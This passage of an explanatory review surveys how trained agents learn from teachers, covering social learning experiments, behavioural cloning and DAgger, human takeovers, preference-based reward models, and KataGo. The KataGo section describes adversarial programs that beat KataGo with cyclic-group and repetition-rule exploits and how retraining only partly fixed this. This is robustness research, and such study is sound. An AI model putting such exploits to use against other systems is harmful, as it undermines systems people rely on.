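| Follows and remembers, both imperfectly | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Needs no expert | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cannot do the task at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two rather different agents can therefore both have a value of 0.75, and an agent with a value of 0 may have mastered the task or failed it completely. Readers also need the raw scores to interpret the metric.

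The team's training method, MEDAL-ADR, is named after its five components: memory, an expert, dropout of that expert, an attention loss, and automatic domain randomisation. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested each by leaving it out. When they replaced the network's memory with ordinary layers of the same size, the agent scored nothing. Without an expert in training, the agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether, much as the solitary agents in Goal Cycle gave up after one tile. The attention loss is an extra training task, like predicting the next view, in which the network predicts where the other player is. Agents trained without it also scored nothing, apparently because they treated the other player as background noise. The task uses the other player's true position as the correct answer during training, but the finished agent does not receive it.

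With dropout, the expert disappears and reappears at random during a training episode. If the expert is always there, the agent learns to follow sooner, but it does not need to remember the route and cannot continue alone. Automatic domain randomisation widens the range of worlds as the agent improves and narrows it if the agent struggles. When the team skipped this and trained on difficult worlds from the start, the agent hardly learned. A fixed random mixture of easy and difficult worlds worked on only some of the tasks.

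Training in a small, flat world that never changed shows why this last ingredient is needed. The agent went through four phases there. It first learned to move about and scored little. It then learned to follow, and the metric rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember, and the metric approached 1. Finally, the metric fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. It became slightly more efficient than the expert, which always drove through the centre of each sphere when touching it would have been enough. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment.

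A long contest under fixed conditions can thus remove an agent's reason to watch a teacher, even after it has learned to do so. The agent may still have been able to learn from a teacher when the metric fell, but it didn't need one on those tasks, and watching no longer increased its reward. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also reports a separate run in which the world grew from 16 to 37 metres across as the agent improved. The metric stayed above 0.7 to the end of that run, and the agent never reached the phase in which it could do without the expert.

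For the final tests, the team fixed the weights of its best agent and used tasks the agent had never trained on. The metric reached 0.85 on four-sphere tasks in obstacle-free worlds larger than any the agent had met in that training run. The agent did less well with five spheres. In a longer test, the expert was present for only the first 900 steps, and the agent kept up a good score for several more stretches of 900 steps, although no training episode had lasted more than 1,800 steps.

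The team tested whether the agent was following the expert or working out the circuit for itself once someone else was present. The circuit had two correct directions, so the expert went one way in some episodes and the other way in others, a method borrowed from studies of imitation in animals. Over 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed was in the expert's direction. The agent also copied wrong routes, so it was taking its information from the expert without checking it against its own reward.

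The evidence about human teachers is limited because it comes from one member of the team, who knew the correct order and recorded a run through each task. The software replayed these recordings as a second player that the agent could not bump into or hold up. The human moved differently from the scripted expert, taking a few seconds to get going and varying the path from one circuit to the next, but the agent still reached 0.85 on the four-sphere tasks without obstacles. The recordings could not wait for the agent when it fell behind, as most people would. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that results from a single player support no statistical claim about people in general.

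They also did not establish whether the agent remembered the order of the colours or just a path over the ground. Moving the spheres at the moment the expert left would have distinguished the two. The difference matters for teaching because a program that has memorised the instructor's path through one junction has learned nothing it can use at the next.

Bhoopchand and colleagues ask whether their recipe is enough outside this family of games, and answer with "a qualified 'no'". The recipe assumes that the learner can see the expert, and that designers can remove the expert at will and generate a large supply of varied worlds. Less obviously, it also assumes that episodes are short, a first reward is easy to find, no mistake is irreversible, and the correct order stays the same until the episode ends. Driving through a road junction violates at least the assumption about mistakes, because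 a crash can't be undone.

### A richer game with no benefit

Jaques, one of the researchers behind Goal Cycle, later helped test the same idea in a much more complex world. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) adapted a fast simulation of a Minecraft-like survival game to support several players and called it Multi-Agent Craftax. Players gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight off zombies. They earn a point for each of 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones.

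The researchers first trained experts with PPO, then trained a new agent alongside them for 100 million steps. In one version the new agent could see the experts throughout, in another only for the first 50 steps of each episode, and in a third not at all. They repeated the first two versions while also training the agent to predict what the other players would do. The table gives the average number of achievements per episode. The experts averaged 15.84.

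| Experts visible | Reward only | With prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | (same comparison) |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Whole episode | 14.44 | 15.44 |

For the agents without the prediction task, the cultural transmission metric is

$$\frac{14.44 + 14.68 - 2 \times 15.44}{2 \times 15.84} \approx -0.056$$

The figure is about −0.010 with the task. Both figures have a margin of error of about 0.08, so neither is clearly different from zero, and seeing the experts brought no measurable benefit.

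Ye and colleagues suspect that the agents were rarely close enough to one another to learn anything. Players in this game spread out to find resources, and an agent can only predict the behaviour of players within its view. When the researchers gave agents a bonus for staying near one another, the agents stayed closer but completed fewer achievements. Agents seem to be stuck because following another player reduces their exploration and resources from the start, but helps only after they have become good at picking up skills from what they see, so until then they do better to walk away.

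A simpler reason the result could hardly have been positive is that the experts had little left to teach. An agent that never saw them was already within 0.4 achievements of them. Even if the watching agents had matched their teachers exactly in both conditions, the metric would have been only $0.40 / 15.84 \approx 0.025$, well inside the margin of error. A stronger teacher was possible in principle, since Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in the single-player game that reached about 90% of the achievements, or roughly 20 of 22, after a billion steps.

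The study also used the metric differently. At DeepMind, the three scores came from one finished agent under three conditions. In Craftax, they came from agents that had each trained under a different condition, so they show whether watching improves training, not whether a finished agent can learn from someone new. The null result still suggests that the prediction task is not enough by itself. Goal Cycle combined that task with a hidden order that experts revealed within seconds, a heavy penalty for guessing, and a small grid in which the experts were rarely far away.

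Agents in Craftax did help one another without watching. In a version where four agents all learned from scratch, an agent that used a crafting table used its own less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if it had picked one of the four agents' tables at random. Using another agent's table saves gathering wood for a new one. A human teacher could similarly help a system by arranging the environment to make the right action easier, even if the system paid no attention to her.

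### Building the habit in

If reward so rarely produces the habit of watching, engineers could program it in directly. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners of this kind, mainly to study how people learn from each other. A learner searched a 10-by-10 grid for four reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average, alongside an expert that knew the area. After ten episodes the expert left, and the learner continued alone for ten more.

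One rule for using the expert, called *value shaping*, adds a fixed bonus $\kappa$ to the learner's value for whatever the expert does:

$$Q(s_{\text{expert}}, a_{\text{expert}}) \leftarrow Q(s_{\text{expert}}, a_{\text{expert}}) + \kappa$$

The other rule, *decision biasing*, leaves the values alone and makes the learner more likely to move towards the expert. Each rule had two versions. One was for a learner that relied only on its table of values, and the other was for a learner that also built a map of where each action leads and used it to practise in simulation.

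While the expert was present, all four did better than the best learner that worked alone. The value shapers reached the expert's level even without a map. These results are consistent with the proof about tables, which concerns whether reward would lead an agent to attend to an expert. Here the learner had no choice, because the researchers had written the rule and tuned its strength to give good results.

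After the expert left, the value shapers performed as before. The learner that had only moved towards the expert, and had no map, collapsed and did worse than a similar learner that had always been alone. It had spent ten episodes following the expert and knew almost nothing about the squares on either side of their path. With a map, the same rule gave the best final performance of all, because the learner could use what it had seen to plan its own routes. In a second experiment, Keßler and colleagues swapped the values of two reward sites after the expert had left. The bonuses now directed some learners to the wrong place, and their scores dropped, but every learner with a map recovered.

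These learners started with no skill, so the simulations do not test whether a program already trained to win can be taught. They do suggest how to teach one. If a racing program chooses its actions by comparing values, engineers could add a bonus for whatever the instructor does in the same situation, without waiting for the program to learn that watching her is useful. Keßler and colleagues gave their learners the expert's position and action directly. A car with a camera, however, would have to infer from the outside that the instructor has pressed the brake, and then recognise that it is in the same situation when it reaches the junction a few seconds later.

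### What the contests would have to include

For the racing program to learn by watching with its weights fixed, its races would have needed to include something that only another driver could see, such as a blocked lane around a bend that moves from race to race. Finding the blocked lane alone would have to earn the program less reward than following the informed driver. The network would also need a memory and, on present evidence, an extra training task that makes it represent the other cars. Some races would have to continue after the informed driver had left, and the tracks would have to keep changing so that the program never learned them all.

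Ordinary self-play gives a program little incentive to learn from what others do. In a race or a game of chess, the opponent is a copy of the program and has no extra information. In poker, a bet is evidence about hidden cards, so a program can benefit from drawing conclusions from other players' actions. But it uses those conclusions to beat the other players, which is different from imitating them. A system trained only to win such contests will probably ignore a silent demonstration, or treat the demonstrator as an obstacle or a rival.

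In all of these experiments, the expert and the learner shared a goal. Ndousse and colleagues leave experts with other goals to future work. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest including such experts in training, so that an agent learns whom to follow and whom to ignore. That would protect the agent against bad teachers, but it could also lead it to ignore a good one. For example, a racing program that has learned to ignore drivers who are not trying to win would probably ignore an instructor who stops to let others pass.

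The goal-order games may offer a way around this problem. The rewarded order changed in every episode, so in a narrow sense the expert was showing the agent what counted as success that time. A designer could widen the range of goals by rewarding speed in some episodes and courtesy in others, so that the program could tell which applied only by watching a driver who knew. A program trained this way might well treat the instructor's stop at the junction as information about its goal. The experiments so far have varied only the order, the number of goals and the terrain, so it is still unclear how far outside the range of trained goals a program could learn from a demonstration.

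## Do demonstrations and corrections carry beyond the cases shown?

A system keeps what it learns by watching only as long as it remembers the episode, and few contests give it any reason to watch. The driving instructor can avoid both problems by recording her own drives and having engineers retrain the racing program's network on them. But she can't record every junction, so the value of the lesson depends on how the program handles the junctions she didn't record.

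### Copying the teacher's actions

Behavioural cloning of a finished policy is a form of fine-tuning. With a softmax output, one training step on a recorded situation raises the score of the teacher's action in proportion to $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$ and lowers the score of every other action in proportion to that action's probability. Suppose the teacher brakes at a junction where the program brakes with probability 0.02 and accelerates with probability 0.95. The step raises the score for braking by 0.98 units and lowers the score for accelerating by 0.95. On an empty straight, where the program already gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.97, the step raises that action's score by only 0.03.

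Most of the change therefore comes from recordings that contradict the program's old habits. The program uses the same weights in every situation, so the change also spreads to situations nobody recorded, where it may help, make no difference or damage an old skill. The penalty doesn't measure these effects.

An untrained network that strays from the recorded situations acts more or less at random, but a racing program is likely to go back to racing. Suppose the instructor always stops behind the white line, but the program brakes slightly late and stops half a car's length over it. None of her recordings start from that position, and the view along the crossing road may look more like a gap between racing cars than like anything in the lesson. If the program accelerates, it ends up in a situation even less like the recordings.

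A short calculation shows how much damage this can do. Let a drive last $T$ steps, let each wrong action cost 1 point, and let the program err with probability $\varepsilon$ per step as long as it stays in situations like the teacher's. In the worst case it never finds its way back, so a first mistake at step $t$ spoils all the $T - t + 1$ steps that remain. The expected cost is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

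With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, this comes to $0.001 \times 5{,}050$, or about 5 wrong actions per drive. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a slightly looser but more general limit, under which a cloned policy's expected total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most $\varepsilon T^2$. That limit is 10 here and would be 40 for a drive of 200 steps.

The limit assumes that the program loses at most 1 point per step and that $\varepsilon$ is its average error over the situations the teacher herself meets. The limit describes the worst case, and a car that drifts a little and steers back will do far better. But the teacher can't lower the limit much by recording more of her own good driving, because she rarely gets into the situations where the program goes wrong.

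### Letting the learner make the mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, published in 2011, was to let the learner drive and have the teacher say what it should have done. Their method, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), starts with a policy cloned from recordings. The policy drives, the software stores the situations it reaches, and the teacher labels each one with the action she would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the network on all of them, and repeat. After a few rounds the examples include cars stopped half over the line, labelled with what the teacher would do there.

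The error rate now describes situations that the learner itself reaches, and the limit becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

apart from a further term that shrinks as the rounds continue. $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to that total if the teacher does all the driving afterwards. If a mistake costs 1 point and the teacher could put it right at once, then $u = 1$. The same error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then adds at most 0.1 wrong actions per drive, a hundredth of the limit for cloning.

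That comparison overstates DAgger's advantage when mistakes are hard to undo. If recovering takes five steps, $u$ is 5 and the limit is 0.5. If one wrong action ruins the entire drive, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the limit returns to 10, because having practised what to do next doesn't help.

Both limits also apply only if the program drives where it was taught. An error rate measured at suburban crossroads gives no information about roundabouts. DAgger extends the teaching to situations that the learner's own mistakes produce, but whether the learner brakes correctly at a new kind of junction depends on which cues the network has learned to brake for.

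DAgger is also awkward for people. The instructor has to label thousands of frames from drives she isn't controlling, and the program has to get into trouble before she can advise it. A later variant, human-gated DAgger, lets her watch and take the controls whenever she is unhappy with the driving, and trains the network on what she does while she is driving.

### Mixing lessons with reward

Engineers can also use a teacher's examples in reward training. Q-learning usually uses a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that each record a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. Training draws steps from the buffer at random and adjusts the value estimates to fit them. The learner needn't have taken those actions, so engineers can add the instructor's drives to the buffer alongside the program's own.

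In an early example, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2018), Hester and colleagues combined human demonstrations with reward training on 42 Atari games. They first trained a network on human play, penalizing it unless it gave the human's action the highest value by some margin, and then kept the human play in the training data during reward training. Over its first million steps, the network did better than a strong method without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. In 14 games it eventually beat the best human demonstration. Because the human examples came first, the result supports using demonstrations to start reward training, but it doesn't show whether they can redirect an AI already trained to win.

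Another approach lets reward training continue but penalises the policy for moving away from the teacher's:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

$R$ is the return, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ. The instructor's own probabilities are unknown, so in practice $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ is a network cloned from her recordings. For a single decision, the policy that scores best gives each action a probability proportional to

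$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

Under the racing reward, pulling out at the junction has a value of 0.6 and holding back 0.4. Suppose the instructor's clone pulls out only 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting policy pulls out about 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, the instructor's lesson has almost no effect, and the policy pulls out more than 99% of the time.

Combining demonstrations with the old reward makes sense when that reward still ranks actions correctly, as on a wet track. The demonstrations guide the program to useful behaviour, and practice improves on it. At a junction, where the racing reward conflicts with the instructor's corrections, the engineers would have to stop the reward training, make the penalty very strong or find a different reward.

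### Taking over from the learner

Recent studies with human teachers mostly use takeovers, in which the person takes control from the AI. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), people supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic with a gamepad. The screen showed where the car would be over the next second if it kept to its current action, and the person took over if that path led to a crash. People controlled the car for about 2,900 of the 10,000 driving steps. The trained policy completed 76% of its drives on roads outside the training set, compared with 95% for a human driver. A policy trained to copy 20,000 steps of ordinary human driving completed none.

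The gap fits the theory of compounding error, but taking over was clearly not enough by itself. Other takeover methods in the same comparison used 3,200 to 6,900 human steps and reached between 1% and 46%. What Cai and colleagues added was a way to stretch each correction. When a person replaced the car's action $a^-$ with $a^+$, the software assumed that the same preference would hold in the next few situations on the predicted path, and trained the policy to reduce

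$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a^- \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, so the penalty falls as the policy more strongly favours the person's action over its own. When a program stood in for the human driver, training that only copied the driver's actions reached 42%, compared with 81% for the full method.

Success rose as the researchers extended the correction from two predicted steps to four, which is less than half a second of driving, but eventually fell as they extended it further. A correction to steer left, for example, may no longer be right a second later. Cai and colleagues derive a performance limit with the same trade-off, in which a longer extension covers more of the situations the car will reach, but more of the assumed preferences are false.

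*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a real robot arm. The operator wore a headset that showed the arm's next 1.5 seconds of movement overlaid on the room, and took control if the movement looked wrong. The robot's network kept proposing movements during the takeover, so the software could pair each rejected proposal with what the operator did instead.

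One of their base policies was X-VLA, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers trained it on 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations of each of three household tasks, then collected five episodes of corrections for each of the nine combinations of task and demonstration count. On average, the base policy succeeded in about 32% of attempts. Success rose to 57.8% with human-gated DAgger, in which the operator made corrections without a preview, and to 76.9% with the new method.

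The biggest gain came in a task of opening a drawer, putting a lemon inside and closing it. The base policy almost never finished the task, but it completed between a third and a half of the stages. Five episodes of correction raised its success rate to between 92% and 100%. Corrections are probably most valuable in cases like this, where one weak step makes a mostly competent policy fail.

Policies also carried corrections over to situations that didn't need them. An operator without a preview often stepped in after a mistake, so the recordings included the movements needed to recover from it, and policies trained on them sometimes made those movements when nothing had gone wrong. Earlier intervention cut this roughly tenfold. When Jiang and colleagues mixed early and late corrections for a smaller network, human-gated DAgger improved on all four of its tasks, but their own method did worse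 than with either kind alone and never completed the carrot-cooking task.

Neither study had people teach an AI that was already trained to win contests. Cai and colleagues' car started with no skill and never received a reward, and Jiang and colleagues' robots had learned from demonstrations. The robot tests also repeated the tasks for which people had given corrections. Only the driving study tried unfamiliar layouts, and those came from the same simulator and had the same goal.

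### Correcting a robot that learned by reward

In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) corrected policies that had learned from reward. One policy steered a simulated four-legged robot using a laser scan of its surroundings. The robot received 10 points for reaching a goal, lost 10 for a collision and got nothing otherwise.

The teacher gave only *relative feedback*, such as "more to the left". From these labels the researchers trained a second network $\phi$ to predict the change the teacher would ask for, and applied it several times to each proposed action:

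$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

If the policy gave a heading of 40 degrees and $\phi$ gave a correction of 2 degrees to the left, the software would adjust the heading and run $\phi$ again, until the corrections became very small. The original policy's weights never changed, so it kept its old skill.

The researchers then rotated the laser readings by 15 degrees, as if someone had knocked the sensor, and the robot's success rate fell from 93% to 72%. Corrections recovered just under half of that loss, bringing the rate to 82% after 500 labels. In a different test, the teacher changed the robot's goal slightly by asking it to pass obstacles on a particular side. The reward-trained robot learned this easily. It had previously chosen each side equally often, but after about 500 labels it used the preferred side 96% of the time, without reaching its goal any less often.

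Corrections did not help the robot in a building with narrow corridors, doorways and thin obstacles that it had not encountered in training. It succeeded 68% of the time without corrections, 65% with corrections of up to 60 degrees, and 61% with corrections of any size, while collisions rose from 4% to 21%.

| Change | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Laser readings rotated by 15 degrees | 72% | 82% |
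| Unfamiliar building, corrections up to 60 degrees | 68% | 65% |
| Unfamiliar building, corrections of any size | 68% | 61% |

The robot succeeded 93% of the time when the teacher corrected every action itself, with no limit on the size of the corrections, but the network trained on the teacher's labels could not reproduce those corrections. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that their method suits local adjustments, not wholesale changes. A rotated sensor needs much the same correction everywhere, whereas in an unfamiliar building the right correction differs from one doorway to the next, so the network has far more to learn from a few hundred labels.

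In all these tests, a route-planning program stood in for the human teacher. In another experiment, a person gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, but those labels guided a robot's initial training. The tests used one robot and one way of storing corrections, so they don't show how well fine-tuning the policy itself would have worked.

### KataGo's blind spot

The longest-running attempt by people to correct a champion AI trained to win contests involves KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. Search is measured in *visits*, and with 64 visits per move KataGo already plays better than any human.

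In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Occasionally a group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones, called a *cyclic group*. The Go program KataGo often evaluates such a group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this weakness by training an *adversary* program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million. It played poor Go otherwise and lost to amateurs, but human experts could learn its strategy and beat KataGo with it.

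Self-play seldom produces these rings. When one does arise, both players misjudge it in the same way because they are copies of each other, so the opponent may not see the chance to exploit the mistake, and the ring's owner loses nothing by it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on it. As players online discovered other arrangements, the developers added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still played both sides in these games and was still rewarded for winning.

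The human teachers therefore chose the starting positions and left the moves to the program, without demonstrating right replies or correcting wrong ones. This helps when the program plays better than its teachers, because copying human moves could have weakened its play, whereas a starting position only affects what it practises. Starting close to the danger also makes it likely that one of the copies will find the capture by chance and that the result will penalise the mistake.

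The method depends on the old reward being right for the new cases, which was true here but would not be for the racing program at a junction.

### How the corrected program fared

The exercises worked against the attack that had inspired them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that later KataGo networks defended well against the original adversary. The team then trained new adversaries against those networks, as Wang and colleagues had begun to do in 2023.

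| KataGo network | Exercises so far | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Hand-written positions | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of the same | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | More of the same | Not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Positions from the two attacks above added | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

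The rates don't form a trend, because each adversary was trained separately and KataGo's search varied, but every round of exercises left adversaries some way to win. The 91% came from an exploit that didn't involve a ring. KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions stopped it from recapturing properly. Training that adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, though the adversary became less effective when KataGo searched further.

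These figures exaggerate the danger in ordinary play, because the adversary practises against a frozen copy of KataGo until it finds a mistake and then steers every game towards it. Few opponents could do that. The equivalent for the racing program would be a hostile driver who had studied it for months. Still, KataGo did make these mistakes, and some of the rings that beat it differed from those in the exercises in ways that a human player would consider trivial.

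### Why new attacks kept working

KataGo may have had too few exercises, at only one game in 1,250. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fix the weakness. Without human teachers, they trained a KataGo network that played 18% of its training games against an adversary. Whenever the network had learned to defend itself, they trained the adversary to find a new attack, and they repeated this for nine rounds.

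In each round the network soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the final network at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary used less than 5% of that network's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. So the training made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

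The training used over 200 times as many of these games as KataGo originally received, so a shortage of games is unlikely to be the explanation, though the games may have lacked variety. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and nine rounds produced only nine main opponents. A Go expert could write a far more systematic set of examples, varying the size of the ring, what lies inside it and how close each side is to capture, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

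Some evidence suggests that varied exercises help a champion more broadly. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a version for a smaller board, trained for several months on games that began from many different positions. The training material included human games and manually chosen openings. In some fast tests on that board, this version was rated up to 200 Elo points stronger than the main network, which means winning about three games in four. But its opponents were ordinary KataGo networks, so the tests measured general strength and not resistance to an adversary.

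Another possible cause was the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches and combines the results. Its developer, David Wu, suggested that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but an adapted cyclic attack still beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games.

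That rules out convolution as a necessary cause, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might behave differently. One commentator on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, withdrew his earlier guess that convolutions were the cause.

In the same discussion, Wu gave an explanation that fits the evidence better. Fights between large groups take an enormous number of forms. Self-play explores the ordinary ones reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns about ordinary fights doesn't transfer well enough to them. Each adversary finds one or two of the many gaps and stops searching. Wu explained the exploit without a ring similarly. Its shape is usually harmless, and the rule that makes it dangerous almost never matters, so the network had learned to ignore the rule. When he changed the rule in these positions, the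 network's predictions stayed the same.

On this account, KataGo learned from the exercises, but only narrowly. A human novice who hears that a ring of stones can be surrounded like any other group can apply the idea to rings of every size. KataGo received only positions and results, and picked up something closer to a set of familiar patterns. Self-play may also contribute to this, because an opponent with the same weaknesses never exposes them. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a varied population of opponents but have not tested whether this would help.

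By July 2026 KataGo's ongoing public training run had produced about 95 million games, with stronger networks added in March and April. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has since released transformer-based networks and claims that they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2025 or 2026 networks against cyclic attacks. Their greater strength may not protect them, since the 2022 network was already far stronger than any human when it lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

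## Can human preferences give the system a new reward?

Unlike KataGo, the racing program needs a new reward, and nobody can easily write it down, since a formula for good driving would have to weigh hesitation against courtesy and allow for a cyclist half hidden behind a van. Leike and colleagues recommend instead fitting a reward model to the instructor's preferences. Using preferences this way changes the program's weights, whereas typing a preference into a language model's context window leaves that model's weights unchanged.

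### Turning choices into numbers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this with large neural networks. The software cuts the policy's behaviour into clips of one or two seconds. A person compares two clips and marks one as better, calls them equal, or says that she can't compare them, in which case the software discards the pair. The software fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The cycle then repeats with clips from the changed policy. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to supply every reward themselves. With the reward model, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

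The reward model gives a number to every step, and a clip's total $R$ is the sum over its steps. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores, converts two totals into the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the probability that she chooses A is $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73. Training then reduces the penalty $-\log P$ for the answer she gave. If she chose A, the penalty is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If she chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes almost three times as strongly to narrow the gap.

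Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference between clips matters. A single answer also doesn't show which moment in the clip she liked. The model can learn that only from many overlapping comparisons. If she keeps preferring clips in which the car stops at the white line, the model assigns more reward to the steps near the line.

People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random and replace $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. This changes 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss from one mistaken answer is at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3. Without this change, a mistake about two clips whose totals differ by 10 would produce a loss of about 10, and training might distort much of what the model had learned in order to reduce it.

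### Backflips and driving level

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as agents trained on the real reward. Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and the agent playing Q\*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents improved substantially but never matched agents trained on the score, even when a program supplied error-free comparisons based on the score.

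In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human judgements did better than one trained on the game's score with the same learning method. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom discovers that overtaking raises the score. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that no existing score rewarded. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and a two-legged one learned to move forward on one leg from 800. They used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It did so for a substantial part of each drive, although changes in the background scenery disrupted this behaviour.

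The Enduro result is close to what the driving instructor wants, since people's comparisons led an agent to drive in a way that would lose the race. But the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the outcome by watching it. More importantly, the agent started with random behaviour and had no habit of overtaking to unlearn, so the experiment does not test whether people can teach an agent that has already been trained on a reward.

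### Starting from a program that already wins

A contest-trained program would have one clear advantage as a pupil, because its first clips would show competent driving. The instructor wouldn't have to use her first hundred judgements to compare clips in which the car hits a wall.

The program's competence also causes a problem, because the teacher can compare only what the program does. Suppose it brakes at the junction 2% of the time and pulls out otherwise. The probability that a random pair of clips shows one of each is $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98$, or about 4%. Of 700 comparisons, about 27 would address the question she cares about, and in nearly all the others she would choose between two ways of pulling out. An untrained policy that braked half the time would make about half of her comparisons useful.

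Engineers could look for more useful pairs to ask people about. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Engineers could also make the program act more randomly for a while, at least in a simulator, or use recordings of the instructor's own driving.

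### Adding demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the two kinds of teaching on nine games. The agents first learned to imitate an expert game tester, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs, the software also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the tester's and recorded the tester's as better, which added comparisons without taking up anyone's time.

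Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most in games where a player must do many things right before scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, presumably because they never did anything worth preferring. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Enduro they hurt performance because the tester was not very good at the game and the method kept pulling the agent back towards his play.

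The table gives average scores in five of the games for the tester, for agents rewarded with the learned reward, and for agents rewarded with the game's own score. Both kinds of agent had the demonstrations, and the learned reward was learned partly from the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Human tester | Learned reward | Game's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
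| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than it appears from the raw gap, because agents in the last column received a reward at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agents' play. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents with a learned reward never learned to come up for air. This is partly because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Clips with rewards of 10 and 11 get the same answer as clips with rewards of 10 and 100. If the driving instructor prefers a slow start to a scraped kerb and also to an injured cyclist, the model can't learn from those two answers which accident is worse, so she also has to compare the accidents with each other.

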